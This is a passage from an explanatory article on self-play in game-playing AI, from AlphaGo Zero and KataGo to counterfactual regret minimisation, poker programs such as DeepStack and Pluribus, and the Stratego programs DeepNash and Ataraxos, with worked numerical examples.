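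The search made AlphaGo much stronger during games, but the policy network never learned from what the search found.

### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, uses no human games. A single network with weights $\theta$ maps the position $s$ to two outputs, $(\mathbf p,v)=f_\theta(s)$. The vector $\mathbf p$ gives a probability for each move, and $v$ evaluates the position for the player to move, on a scale from −1 to +1. The network starts with random weights, so both outputs are useless at first.

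Before each move the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which in AlphaGo Zero consists of 1,600 simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and follows moves already in the search tree until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the running average of every move on the path. At each step down the tree, the simulation follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

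$$Q(s,a)+c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions reached through the move so far. $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network assigned to the move, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have passed through it. The second term is an exploration bonus that is larger for moves with a high $P(s,a)$ and shrinks as $N(s,a)$ grows. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets the size of the bonus.

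Take a position with three legal moves, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let $c_{\text{puct}}=1$. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that every simulation through A returns −0.1, every one through B returns +0.3 and every one through C returns −0.2. (In a real search each simulation reaches a different position, so the evaluations vary.) After four simulations, A has one visit and B has three:

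| Move | $P$ | Visits | $Q$ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.6 × 2/2 = 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | +0.3 | 0.3 × 2/4 = 0.15 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 × 2/1 = 0.20 | 0.20 |

The fifth simulation goes to A, although B has the better average, because A has a high probability and only one visit so far. This second visit cuts A's bonus, and the next three simulations go to B. C gets its first visit on the seventeenth simulation. After 20 simulations, A has 5 visits, B has 14 and C has 1.

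The program turns these counts into search probabilities $\boldsymbol\pi$ of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. B is now almost three times as probable as A, although the network alone had made A twice as probable as B. For the first 30 moves of a training game, AlphaGo Zero picks its move at random according to $\boldsymbol\pi$. After that it plays the move with the most visits.

### What the network learns from a game

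When the game ends, the program labels every position with the result $z$ from the point of view of the player to move. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log\mathbf p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term moves the evaluation towards the result. The second moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search. The third is a small penalty on large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games.

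Suppose the network evaluated the example position at $v=0.1$ and the player to move went on to win. The first term is $(1-0.1)^2=0.81$. The second is $-(0.25\ln 0.6+0.70\ln 0.3+0.05\ln 0.1)\approx1.09$. It would fall to its minimum of about 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. Training therefore raises $v$ and shifts probability from A to B.

If the player had lost, the first term would have been $(-1-0.1)^2=1.21$ and training would have lowered $v$. The second term would have stayed the same, and B would still have gained probability. This largely avoids the problem in the four-counter game, where strengthening all of the winner's moves also strengthened a blunder. In AlphaGo Zero, a move becomes more likely because the search gave it more weight, regardless of who won. The result affects move choice only indirectly, by improving the evaluations that later searches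 use.

The new network then guides the search in the next round of games. Because the search starts from better probabilities and evaluations, it usually finds better moves again. But if $v$ overrates the positions after B, the search will favor B, the network will be trained to play it, and only the results of later games can correct the mistake.

Go has no dice to vary the games, so AlphaGo Zero has to add its own randomness. It gets some variety by picking moves in proportion to how often the search visited them. It also mixes random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25 percent, so that even a move to which the network gave a low probability may get a visit. The search can still reject the move if it turns out badly.

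Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently invented the same training loop, which they call *expert iteration* in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The tree search is a slow "expert" that finds good moves, and the network is a fast "apprentice" that learns to imitate the expert and then guides the next search. The first version of their paper appeared after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before that paper came out.

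Anthony and colleagues worked on 9×9 Hex with about 100,000 times less computation than DeepMind, and they tested separately some steps that DeepMind did not. A tree search with a trained policy network won 97 percent of games against the plain search, whereas a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56 percent. An apprentice network trained on the full distribution of the expert's visits was about 50 rating points stronger than one trained only on the expert's chosen move, although both predicted that move about equally well. The distribution shows when two moves are almost equally good, so training can focus on the decisions that matter.

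Their final program won 75 percent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former Olympiad champion, when both used the same number of simulations. A newer version of MoHex, which they could not test against, was about 250 points stronger than MoHex 1.0 on a slightly larger board.

### What AlphaGo Zero achieved

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice from scratch. The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. At the end of the run, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, using 4 of Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs) while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

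The second run used a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. Its main opponent was AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero won 89–11. Silver and colleagues also rated the programs in a tournament with five seconds per move:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
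| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Without any look-ahead, the network plays almost as well as the earlier full program that beat the European champion. Search adds 2,130 Elo points. Taken literally, the Elo formula implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search, although this figure is inferred from results against players of intermediate strength. The network has learned a lot from search, but it can't replace searching from the current position.

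Better network design accounts for part of the improvement over AlphaGo Lee. Silver and colleagues compared four kinds of network trained on the same games. Using a *residual* network, whose extra connections make very deep networks easier to train, added over 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. The 100–0 score therefore reflects the better network design as well as the advantage of self-play over human games.

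For a more direct comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design to predict moves from human games. It started out stronger than the self-taught program, AlphaGo Zero, and remained better at predicting both the moves and the winners of professional games. AlphaGo Zero nevertheless beat it within 24 hours of training. But the use of human games wasn't the only difference between them, because the human-trained network was never trained to improve on its examples through search. AlphaGo Master provides a fairer comparison, since it started from human games and then went through the same kind of self-play. It still lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, but it also relied on hand-designed features and on simulating games to the end, so human data may not have been the reason it lost.

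AlphaGo Zero learned some things in a different order from people. After 3 hours of training it focused on capturing stones, as human beginners do, and after 19 hours it had grasped territory and which groups of stones can survive. It discovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. Yet it was slow to understand *ladders*, which people learn early. In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group as it tries to escape, often across the whole board, and a single distant stone can decide the outcome. Silver and colleagues found this delay surprising and offered no explanation. One plausible reason is that the network builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, while a person can follow a ladder across the board with a simple rule.

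### AlphaZero and the argument about Stockfish

AlphaZero applied almost the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero to chess and shogi. Those games can be drawn, so it predicts the expected result instead of the chance of winning. AlphaGo Zero rotated and reflected its Go positions to get eight times as much training data, but AlphaZero doesn't do this because pawns in chess move in only one direction. AlphaGo Zero also switched to a new network only after that network won 55 percent of a 400-game trial, while AlphaZero keeps updating one network.

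AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, using 5,000 TPUs to generate 44 million games. It overtook Stockfish after four hours. Stockfish used *alpha-beta search*, which assumes that each side picks its best move and skips lines that can't affect the choice. Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second, while AlphaZero examined 80,000.

Earlier chess programs based on Monte Carlo tree search had been much weaker than alpha-beta programs. Silver and colleagues suggest that a neural network might reverse this because Monte Carlo tree search averages many evaluations, so the network's occasional large errors tend to cancel. Alpha-beta search instead passes the single best-looking evaluation up the tree, and that is often one of the large errors.

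In the 2017 preprint, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish 8, and 25 of the wins came with the white pieces. Chess programmers soon objected to the conditions. Stockfish had 64 processor threads but only 1 GB of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, which they considered far too little. The fixed minute per move kept it from spending longer on difficult decisions. It also played without its usual book of prepared openings, and a newer version was available.

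Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported new matches against Stockfish in the 2018 journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Stockfish now ran on 44 processor cores, as in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main competition for chess programs. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish, against Stockfish with a strong opening book, and from the opening positions used in the TCEC. It still beat Stockfish when given a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

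These matches addressed the main complaints, but they also suggest that the complaints were partly justified. With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64 percent in the first match and 57 percent in the second, so its lead under the Elo formula fell from about 100 points to about 50. If the games were independent, chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, though the second match also used a different training run. No match could settle whether the hardware was equal, because Stockfish can't use TPUs.

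The same settings also worked for shogi and Go. In the matches reported in the journal paper, AlphaZero won 91 percent of its shogi games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, and 61 percent of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. Repeated training runs produced programs of similar strength.

### What KataGo added

Few people could afford the computing needed to repeat AlphaZero's training. Wu (2019) estimates in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that AlphaZero's main Go run took about 41 TPU-years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication, took the equivalent of about 74 years on one graphics processor (GPU). Wu's program, KataGo, passed ELF's strength after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years. It won 239 of 400 games against ELF when both programs used the same number of simulations.

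Part of the saving comes from varying the length of the searches. In AlphaZero's training, each game provides only one result for training the evaluation, so the evaluation benefits from many quick games. But the move probabilities need long searches, because a short search rarely departs from the moves the network already rates highest. KataGo therefore runs a full search on only a quarter of its turns, initially with 600 simulations, and a quick search of 100 on the rest. It trains only on the positions with a full search. The average is 225 simulations per turn, so the same computation yields roughly 2.7 times as many games as full searches throughout.

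*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which treats KataGo as its closest precedent, warns that a chess program may do better to spend its computation differently from a Go program.

KataGo also learns more from each finished game by training its network to predict, besides the result, who will own each point of the board at the end and the final score difference. If a player loses because of one misjudged corner, the ownership target helps show where the mistake was, which the result alone does not. Schraudolph and colleagues had used the same idea on their small board. These targets need no human judgement, since the rules that decide the winner also determine the score and the territory. The network also learns to predict the opponent's next move, with the target taken from the opponent's own search. KataGo uses this prediction only to help the network learn, never to choose a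 move.

To measure each change, Wu removed one at a time in training runs of about two days and estimated how much longer training then took to reach the same strength:

| Change removed | Training time needed |
|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | 1.65 times |
| Layers that summarise the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 times |
| Mix of full and quick searches | 1.37 times |
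| Opponent's-reply target | 1.30 times |
| Forced exploration of some moves, with the extra visits removed from the targets | 1.25 times |

The factors multiply to about nine, well short of the fiftyfold saving over ELF. Wu suspects that several of the changes matter more in longer runs, and that some of the remaining difference comes from engineering. One of the Go-specific inputs marks stones that can be captured in a ladder, a pattern that AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn. KataGo starts from random play and uses no human games, but it gets more help from its programmer than AlphaGo Zero did.

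### How the strongest programs train in 2026

KataGo is still training by self-play. According to its project page, a five-month run that ended in June 2020 surpassed the 19-day network within 12 to 14 days. Volunteers have since continued that training on their own computers. Wang and colleagues put the total by the time of their study at more than 15,000 GPU-days, about thirty times the computation used in the 2019 run. KataGo's training site announced another large, very strong network in April 2026. KataGo has adopted *transformers*, the network design behind large language models. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis company AI Sensei, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights at nearly the same speed.

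In chess, the closest successor to AlphaZero is Leela Chess Zero, an open project whose networks learn from self-play games. The project's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that Stockfish, its main rival, had begun to use a network trained on Leela's games. By then Stockfish had replaced its hand-written evaluation with a small network that is quick to update after each move, so it could keep its fast alpha-beta search. The release notes for Stockfish 14 describe training on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated and billions that Stockfish had evaluated. For version 18, in 2026, Stockfish's developers reported using more than 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations. By version 19, later that year, the training set had grown to hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network.

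Stockfish therefore learns from game results indirectly. Leela's large network learns to predict results through self-play, and Stockfish's small network learns to reproduce Leela's evaluations fast enough for a much deeper search. Newer backgammon programs learn from GNU Backgammon's evaluations in the same way. Stockfish has since overtaken Leela in competition. A contributor to the forum discussion *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (2026) noted in February that Stockfish had beaten Leela in each of the last six TCEC finals. Others in the discussion argued over which program had the better hardware, since Leela runs on graphics processors and Stockfish on ordinary ones.

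## How does self-play work when information is hidden?

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, but poker players can't see each other's cards. A very small betting game shows why AlphaZero's method doesn't carry over to poker.

Two chips are already in the pot. The bettor draws a high or a low card with equal chance, looks at it, and either bets two more chips or checks. After a check, a high card wins the pot and a low card loses it. After a bet, the caller, who can't see the card, either folds and gives up the pot or matches the two chips. If the caller matches, a high card again wins and a low card loses. The bettor should always bet the high card. The hard decision is how often to bluff by betting the low one:

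| Bettor bluffs with a low card | Caller's average gain from calling a bet | Bettor's average winnings against the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −2 | 1 |
| Half the time | 0 | 1.5 |
| Always | +1 | 1 |

The caller folds to every bet if the bettor never bluffs and always calls if the bettor always bluffs, so the bettor earns too little either way. The equilibrium strategy is to bluff half the time.

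The caller sees a two-chip bet in all three rows, but calling is worth −2, 0 or +1 depending on what the bettor would have done with the other card. An evaluation based only on the visible situation therefore has no single value to learn. The bettor's best bluffing rate also depends on how often the caller calls, so neither player's decision can be worked out without considering the other's.

Looking ahead doesn't solve this either. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) show why in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The equilibrium is to play rock and paper 40 percent of the time each and scissors 20 percent. Against an opponent who plays this mix, rock, paper and scissors all average zero. A chess-style search that looks one move ahead sees only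 those zeros, so it has no basis for choosing the right mix over playing rock every time. It would have to account for how the opponent's best reply changes as rock becomes more likely.

### Why the average of play can settle when play itself doesn't

Hidden information also disrupts training. Suppose each new version of a program learns the best response to the previous one. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, if one version always plays rock, the next always plays paper, the next scissors, and the next rock again. Each version beats its predecessor in every game, but the program never improves.

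In 1951 George Brown proposed *fictitious play*, in which each new version responds to the average of all earlier versions. In rock-paper-scissors, if the program starts with one throw of rock and breaks ties by repeating its last shape, it then throws paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times and paper 12 times. It still cycles through the shapes, but more and more slowly, and the overall proportions even out. A best response to the average wins 0.16 points per game after these 31 throws, but only 0.027 after 976. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the average approaches equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies.

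Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain that a program can play an average of its earlier versions in a longer game by picking one at random before the game and following it to the end. They note that the main drawback is that each step of the method needs a new best response, and finding one in a large game takes an entire training run.

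### Regret matching

*Regret matching* avoids computing best responses. A move's *regret* is how much more the player would have scored with that move than they actually scored, added up over all games so far.

Suppose a player throws scissors and loses to rock, scoring −1. Rock would have drawn, so its regret is 1. Paper would have won, so its regret is 2, and the regret for scissors is 0. The player now chooses each shape in proportion to its positive regret, so rock a third of the time and paper two thirds. Suppose both players throw paper in the next game. Rock would have lost, so its total falls to 0, while scissors would have won, so its total rises to 1. The next mix is two thirds paper and one third scissors.

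Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that total regret over $T$ games under this rule grows no faster than a constant times $\sqrt T$. Average regret per game therefore shrinks towards zero, whatever the opponent does.

If both players use regret matching in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach equilibrium. Let $\bar u$ be the first player's average result. The first player's average regret is the score of a best response to the second player's average strategy, minus $\bar u$. The second player's average regret is the score of a best response to the first player's average strategy, plus $\bar u$, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Adding the two regrets cancels $\bar u$ and leaves twice the exploitability of the average strategies. The exploitability therefore shrinks to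 zero when both regrets do.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

A poker strategy covers every hand and every sequence of bets, so there are far too many strategies for a program to keep a regret for each. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which runs regret matching separately at each *information set*, a group of situations that the player to move can't tell apart. In the betting game, the caller facing a bet has one information set containing two situations, one for each card the bettor may hold.

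CFR gives an information set $I$ of player $i$ the value

$$v(I,\sigma)=\sum_{h\in I}\pi_{-i}(h)\sum_z \pi(h,z)\,u(z).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the current pair of strategies, $h$ is one of the situations in $I$, and $z$ is a way the game can end, with result $u(z)$ for player $i$. The probability of getting from $h$ to $z$ is $\pi(h,z)$. The weight $\pi_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that chance and the opponent's choices lead to $h$, leaving out player $i$'s own choices. It is "counterfactual" because it assumes player $i$ was trying to get there. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), leaving those choices out lets the program keep learning about situations that its current strategy rarely reaches.

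The regret for action $a$ after $T$ rounds is

$$R^T(I,a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(v(I,\sigma^t_{I\to a})-v(I,\sigma^t)\right),$$

where $\sigma^t_{I\to a}$ is the round's strategy changed so that the player always chooses $a$ at $I$. Suppose the bettor currently bets with both cards and the caller calls half the time. Each card has weight one half, so calling has the value $\tfrac12(-2)+\tfrac12(4)=1$, folding has the value 0 and the caller's current mix has the value 0.5. The regrets are +0.5 for calling and −0.5 for folding, so in the next round the caller always calls. The bettor then starts to regret bluffing and cuts back, which makes folding attractive again. The strategies can keep swinging like this while their averages approach the equilibrium.

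*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) sets out why the separate calculations fit together: the regrets at the information sets, added up, are an upper bound on the player's regret over the whole game. The argument about two regret-matching players then applies to poker. The exploitability of the average strategies is at most a constant times

$$\frac{|\mathcal I|\sqrt{|\mathcal A|}\,\Delta}{\sqrt T},$$

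where $|\mathcal I|$ is the number of information sets, $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions and $\Delta$ the range of possible payoffs. Four times as many rounds halve the bound, and in practice CFR converges much faster.

CFR is a form of self-play, and the results it uses come only from the rules of the game. But the basic version goes through the whole game tree on every iteration instead of playing sample games, and it outputs its average strategy across iterations rather than its latest one. Zinkevich and colleagues used it to solve simplified versions of limit hold'em, in which bets have a fixed size, with up to $10^{12}$ states. By 2015, the program Cepheus had used a faster variant, CFR+, to essentially solve two-player limit hold'em.

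### Searching with hidden cards

Two-player no-limit hold'em allows bets of almost any size and has more than $10^{160}$ decision points. Programmers at first merged similar hands and bets until about $10^{14}$ situations remained, then solved that smaller game. Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a *big blind* (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. Professionals consider a lead of 50 large, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. In 2015 Claudico, a program built on such a simplified game, lost to professionals by 91.

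*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid et al., 2017) brought back look-ahead search. At each decision, the program uses CFR to solve the part of the game just ahead, then discards the solution rather than storing a complete strategy. To keep successive solutions consistent, it records how likely it would be to have reached this point with each possible hand, and how much the opponent could expect to win with each hand. The new solution must not let the opponent expect to win more than the old one did.

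DeepStack also needs an evaluation for the positions where its search stops. Its network takes in the probabilities of both players' hands and returns a value for every hand each player might hold. This deals with the problem in the betting game, because the network gets a different input when the player betting often bluffs than when that player never does. Moravčík and colleagues trained the main networks on 11 million random poker situations that they had solved with CFR.

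DeepStack played 44,852 hands of poker against 33 professionals in late 2016 and won by an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A statistical correction for luck lowered the average only to 486. These figures probably overstate its lead over the best players, since its estimated margin was 394 against the only 11 who finished the requested 3,000 hands. It beat ten of those 11 by a statistically significant margin.

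In January 2017, Libratus, built by Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four specialists in the two-player game, who were stronger opponents. It played the early part of each hand with a strategy computed for a simplified version of the game, then computed a new strategy for the situation near the end. Brown and colleagues report a margin of 147, with a standard deviation of 39.

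ReBeL uses search during training as well as in matches, as AlphaZero does. Its paper explains the idea with a card game in which only a referee sees the players' cards. On each turn, the player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the card they actually hold. Everybody can then work out how likely each player is to hold each card, so no player has private information. The position in this game is a *public belief state*, which consists of the visible events plus the probabilities of each player's possible cards. It has a definite value, which self-play can learn.

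ReBeL learns from belief states that arise in its own games. Brown and colleagues compare DeepStack's training on random situations to learning Go from boards with randomly placed stones. In a simplified form of hold'em, a network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful, while the self-play version came close to equilibrium. ReBeL then beat Dong Kim, who had done best of the four specialists against Libratus, by 165 over 7,500 hands. The standard deviation was 69, so the result is good evidence of a win but a rough estimate of its size.

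*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) describes a single algorithm that plays both poker and chess. It runs CFR on a small search tree and gradually extends the tree towards the most relevant positions. Schmid and colleagues tested it only against other programs. It beat Slumbot, a strong poker program, by an average of 7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and won 55 percent of its games against the best program for Scotland Yard, a board game about catching a hidden fugitive. But in Go it won only 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero. Schmid and colleagues suspect that CFR is a less efficient way to search when nothing is hidden.

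### Pluribus and the loss of the guarantee

Pluribus, also by Brown and Sandholm, beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. Self-play first produced several complete strategies without search. During a game, Pluribus searched a few moves ahead and modeled each player as choosing one of these strategies for the rest of the hand. Because opponents could choose, the search had to account for more than one style of play.

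Despite this success, CFR's average strategies aren't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with six players. The proof for regret matching relies on two players' average results cancelling because one player's gain is the other's loss. With six players, one player's gain is no longer a single opponent's loss, so the proof doesn't apply.

With more than two players, even an equilibrium strategy wouldn't offer the same protection. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a chip. "Everyone chooses heads" and "everyone chooses tails" are both equilibria, because anyone who switches alone pays two chips. But a player who follows the heads equilibrium while the other two follow the tails equilibrium loses two chips every time. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy secures at least the value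 of the game, whichever strategy the opponent follows. Pluribus's wins are strong evidence of how it does against professionals like those it played, but no theorem guarantees similar results against other opponents.

### DeepNash and Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. ReBeL can assign a probability to each of the 1,326 possible hands a hold'em player might have, but this approach can't feasibly work in Stratego because there are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements.

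DeepMind's DeepNash therefore does without search. Its network chooses moves directly and learns by self-play, and a change to the rewards keeps the learning from going in circles. When player $i$ chooses action $a_i$ and the opponent chooses $a_{-i}$, the reward becomes

$$r_i-\eta\log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\pi_i^{\mathrm{reg}}(a_i)}+\eta\log\frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\pi_{-i}^{\mathrm{reg}}(a_{-i})}.$$

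Here $r_i$ is the ordinary reward, $\pi$ is the current strategy and $\pi^{\mathrm{reg}}$ is a fixed reference strategy. The parameter $\eta$ sets how much reward a player loses to the opponent for choosing a move more often than the reference does. The altered game has a single resting point, and learning moves towards it instead of circling. That point becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. For simple games, theorists have proved that the sequence of resting points leads to an equilibrium of the original game.

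DeepNash learned to bluff from these games alone. In one game it chased an enemy 8 with an unrevealed Scout, one of the weakest pieces, as if the Scout were the 10, the strongest. The opponent attacked the Scout with its Spy, which can capture a 10, and lost the Spy.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon in April 2022 and took third place in its rankings. Perolat and colleagues call this human expert level. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, object that most players had already left Gravon and that DeepNash's opponents there were far below the top players. The opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses to exploit in later games. At the 2023 world championship, where players knew this, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and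 most of the highest-ranked players who played it beat it.

### Were special algorithms necessary?

For years, researchers assumed that games with hidden information required methods based on fictitious play or counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). A simpler alternative is a *policy-gradient* method, which makes moves more likely when they lead to better results, much as AlphaGo's self-play did. Without modification, such methods can cycle through strategies and never settle on one. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that other researchers had tuned them badly.

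Their argument starts from *magnetic mirror descent*, a method that Samuel Sokota and others published in 2023. It chooses the next strategy by

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[q(a)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t),$$

where $q(a)$ is the estimated value of a move and KL measures how far apart two strategies are. The $\alpha$ term pulls play towards a reference $\rho$, usually random play. The last term keeps each step small, with $\eta$ as the step size.

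Suppose two copies of a program both play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Paper then averages +0.25 per game, rock 0 and scissors −0.25. With $\eta=0.5$ and no pull towards random play ($\alpha=0$), one update gives 49.8 percent rock, 28.2 percent paper and 22.0 percent scissors. The program moves towards paper and away from scissors, which is how the cycle begins. With $\alpha=1$, the update gives 44.2, 30.2 and 25.6 percent. Scissors becomes more common even though it is losing, because the pull moves all three probabilities towards one third. Random play is the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors but not in most games, so the pull has to weaken as training goes on.

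Standard policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which is widely used outside games, contain similar terms. Rudolph and colleagues compared three such methods with four specialised ones, including DeepNash's, in 7,000 training runs. They used five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, such as liar's dice and a form of noughts and crosses in which players can't see each other's moves. None of the specialised methods did better overall than the standard ones, and most did clearly worse.

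This is good evidence against dismissing the simple methods, but it doesn't settle which kind of method is best. Four of the five games were very similar, every run stopped after 10 million steps, and the tests included only one version of each specialised method. Sokota was also on the team that tuned the rival methods. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge these limits and published every run so that others can check the tuning.

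Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) gave the simple methods some theoretical support in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*. They proved that the best strategy one such method finds during training approaches the equilibrium of a slightly altered game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used plain policy-gradient self-play to train a program for an online strategy game with hidden information, rewarding it only for wins and losses. After a week of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. They didn't repeat the comparison of algorithms, but they showed that the simple approach can work in a much larger game.

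### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues used the same approach to build Ataraxos, which plays Stratego. Early in training, the program makes large updates with a strong pull towards random play, then gradually reduces both. If the pull weakens too quickly, the program improves fast at first, but then becomes predictable, stops learning and is often easy to exploit.

Ataraxos can also search, which DeepNash could not. A second network learns from self-play games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. The training program has the true arrangement, so it can check these predictions. Before each move, Ataraxos samples plausible arrangements, plays out candidate moves up to 40 moves deep, and makes one more small update to its strategy for that decision. The search takes about 1.3 seconds per move and raises Ataraxos's rating from 2,095 to 2,218.

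The search has to stay close to the original network because it uses copies of that network to play both sides, and could otherwise end up choosing moves that work only against that network. Without the term that keeps the search close, the rating falls to 1,733, far below that of the network alone.

In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. If the games were independent, a player facing an equal opponent would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games only about once in 3,900 tries. They weren't independent, because Niemeijer could adapt. He knew that Ataraxos would not change its strategy, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned $100 for each win. This makes the series a much harder test than DeepNash's games on Gravon, though it involved only one opponent. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to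 the 2025 world championship. The work later appeared in *Nature*, as Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reported that October.

Training Ataraxos took 163 million games and cost less than $8,000. DeepNash needed about 5.5 billion games, and Sokota and colleagues estimate that its training would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices. Part of the saving comes from a very fast simulator, but Ataraxos also learned more from each game. The two programs have never played each other. When Sokota and colleagues proposed a match, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

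## How much could the best possible opponent win from a poker program?

Pim Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in Ataraxos, and somebody with more time might have found some. In a few games, researchers can replace this search with a calculation. They hold the program's strategy fixed, compute the best response to it and see how much that response wins.

Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a fifth of them, for an average of 0.3 per round. Always playing rock averages −0.1, and always playing scissors averages −0.2. A mixture of the three can't average more than the best of them, so paper is a best response. The value of the game is 0, so the player's exploitability is 0.3.

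### A best response that can't see the other card

Poker makes this harder because the best response can't depend on the other player's cards, which the rules hide. The standard small example is Kuhn poker, played with just a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card. The first player either checks or bets one more chip. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player can check too, or bet and leave the first player to call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

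In this example, the first player always bets a king, always checks a queen, and bluffs with a jack half the time. After checking, they call a bet two thirds of the time with a queen and always fold a jack.

Suppose the second player holds the queen and faces a bet. The first player was equally likely to be dealt the jack or the king, but bets every king and only half the jacks, so the king is now twice as likely as the jack. Calling averages $\tfrac23(-2)+\tfrac13(2)=-0.67$ chips and folding loses 1, so the best response is to call. The second player can't see the first player's card, so must call against both. A player who could peek would fold to the king and call the jack, breaking even on average. A calculation that allowed peeking would therefore overstate the exploitability.

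Doing the same at every decision, from the end of the hand backwards, gives the complete best response:

| Second player's card | Facing a bet | After a check | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Fold | Check or bet | −1 |
| Queen | Call | Check or bet | −0.25 |
| King | Call | Bet | +1.58 |

The three cards are equally likely, so the best response wins an average of 0.111 chips per hand. With perfect play on both sides, the second player would win 0.056, so the first player's strategy loses an extra 0.056. If the first player bluffed with a third of the jacks and changed nothing else, the best response would win only 0.056.

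Nobody knows the value of a large game, but Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) explain in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* that this doesn't matter if players alternate seats. The values for the two seats then cancel, so the exploitability is the average of what the two best responses win, one from each seat.

### What the calculation revealed about competition programs

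In hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares up to five public ones. Two-player limit hold'em has $9.17\times10^{17}$ possible states, and visiting each once would take about ten years at three billion states per second. Johanson and colleagues cut the time to about a day on 72 processors without approximation.

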